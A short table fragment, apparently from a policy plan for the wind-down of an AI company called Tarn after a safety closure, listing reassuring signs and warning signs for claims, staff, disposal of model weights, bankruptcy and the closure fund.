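| Claims | Supply contracts cap what Tarn owes after a safety closure | Minimum payments exceed Tarn's cash |
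| Staff | The trust holds money for the bonuses | The security team leaves first |
| Disposal of weights | Custodians have signed, and a date for deletion is fixed | A lender takes the weights as collateral, or managers begin talks with a buyer |
| Bankruptcy | A state official knows the plan and can act despite the stay | Tarn files without warning and asks to reject its contract with the Council |
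| Money | The fund matches the latest estimate | Tarn borrows from it or postpones an instalment |
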